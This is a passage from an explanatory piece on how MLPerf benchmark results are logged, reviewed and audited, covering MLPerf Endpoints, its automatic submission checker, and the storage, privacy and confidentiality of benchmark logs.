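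For inference (running a trained model), submitters must measure their systems with a standard load generator. It sends the requests and writes the logs, as MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference LoadGen python bindings* explains. Each test produces a summary log, a detailed log and, for accuracy tests, a log of the model's outputs. AMD's instructions for repeating its Inference v6.0 result include a typical summary. It lists a speed of 103,480 tokens per second, marks the result as valid, and shows that the test ran long enough and had enough requests.

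Training benchmarks need repeated runs because training times vary. MLCommons estimates that averaging still leaves an uncertainty of roughly ±2.5% for image benchmarks and ±5% for the others. AMD gives instructions for the ten training runs behind its Llama 2 70B fine-tuning result, with the logs saved for each. By the usual rule, the published time is the average of the middle eight.

Each submitter must then review at least one competitor's submission, and reviewers file objections that cite the offending lines of code. Because they are competing, they have a strong motive to find problems, which academic referees usually lack. The committee's deliberations are confidential, though, and submitters can withdraw results during the final week of the review, so the public sees only the results that remain.

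Inference submissions contain one performance run per test, so readers cannot tell from the log how many runs the company made before it got a good one. Audits help detect unrepresentative results. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes how an auditor connects to the submitter's machine, repeats chosen tests and compares the results, usually treating a difference of 2% as material. If the maker of system B had submitted its best run of 118, an auditor who measured 105 would have found a material difference.

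The auditor can also test for cheating that would not show up in any log. For example, they may ask the submitter to remove a layer from the model. The answers should become much worse while the speed stays about the same. If the answers stay good, the system may be returning stored results.

In March 2026, MLCommons introduced MLPerf Endpoints, a version of MLPerf for language-model services. Its test program can measure any server that accepts requests over a network, and submitters can publish reviewed results at any time instead of twice a year. The charts show only the operating points that submitters measured and do not connect them with lines, because a server can fail or slow down sharply between two good measurements. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, each point links to a report on that run.

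MLCommons also provides a program that checks submissions to Endpoints automatically. It requires between 7 and 32 measured points, each with a summary log and a detailed log, and compares the stored throughput with a value calculated from other figures. It also checks that completed and failed requests add up to the number issued. A load generator that counted failures as completions would pass this last check, because the total would still be right. A shared load generator is better protection, since many companies depend on it and have reason to look for its errors.

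Research groups could use this part of MLPerf without joining the rest. The invented group could run the Endpoints program against both its own server and the existing engine, and publish both sets of logs. It would have to label the figures unverified, because MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require this for results that MLCommons has not reviewed. Groups with unusual workloads, such as requests for hundreds of adapters, would probably still need to write part of the test themselves.

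### Storage, privacy and confidentiality

Timing logs are usually small. A ten-minute test at 100 requests per second produces 60,000 lines, or about 6 MB at 100 bytes each, so a hundred such tests need roughly 600 MB. Recording the time of every token takes more space. At 300 tokens per answer and 8 bytes per token, the same hundred tests would need about 14 GB, which a public archive can still manage.

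Logs of a model's full outputs can be very large. MLPerf submitters shorten them with a standard tool, which MLCommons' *Submission Generation* includes in its automatic packaging of results. Submitters must keep the original logs in case reviewers ask for them. An academic group could do the same, but the originals could be lost when students leave or disks fail, so it would be safer to put them in an archive.

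Privacy is a problem mainly for logs of real users' requests, whose prompts may contain personal information. A group can delete the text before sharing the logs, because checking a speed claim requires only the times and lengths. Even then, a company may not want competitors to learn how many requests it receives or when. Most research experiments use public or synthetic prompts, so neither concern applies to them.

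MLPerf requires all software to be available for systems that are on sale. For products not yet on sale and for internal research systems, companies may keep some code private and identify it by a revision number or a hash-like checksum. Auditors sign a non-disclosure agreement before they get access to a machine.

K-Veritas offers a similar compromise for data. In the language-model record, the researcher withheld 50 files of training text, but the signed report includes their hashes. If a dispute arose, the researcher could show the files to an auditor, who could confirm that they match the hashes. Everyone else would have to rely on the auditor, because they cannot recalculate anything from a hash.
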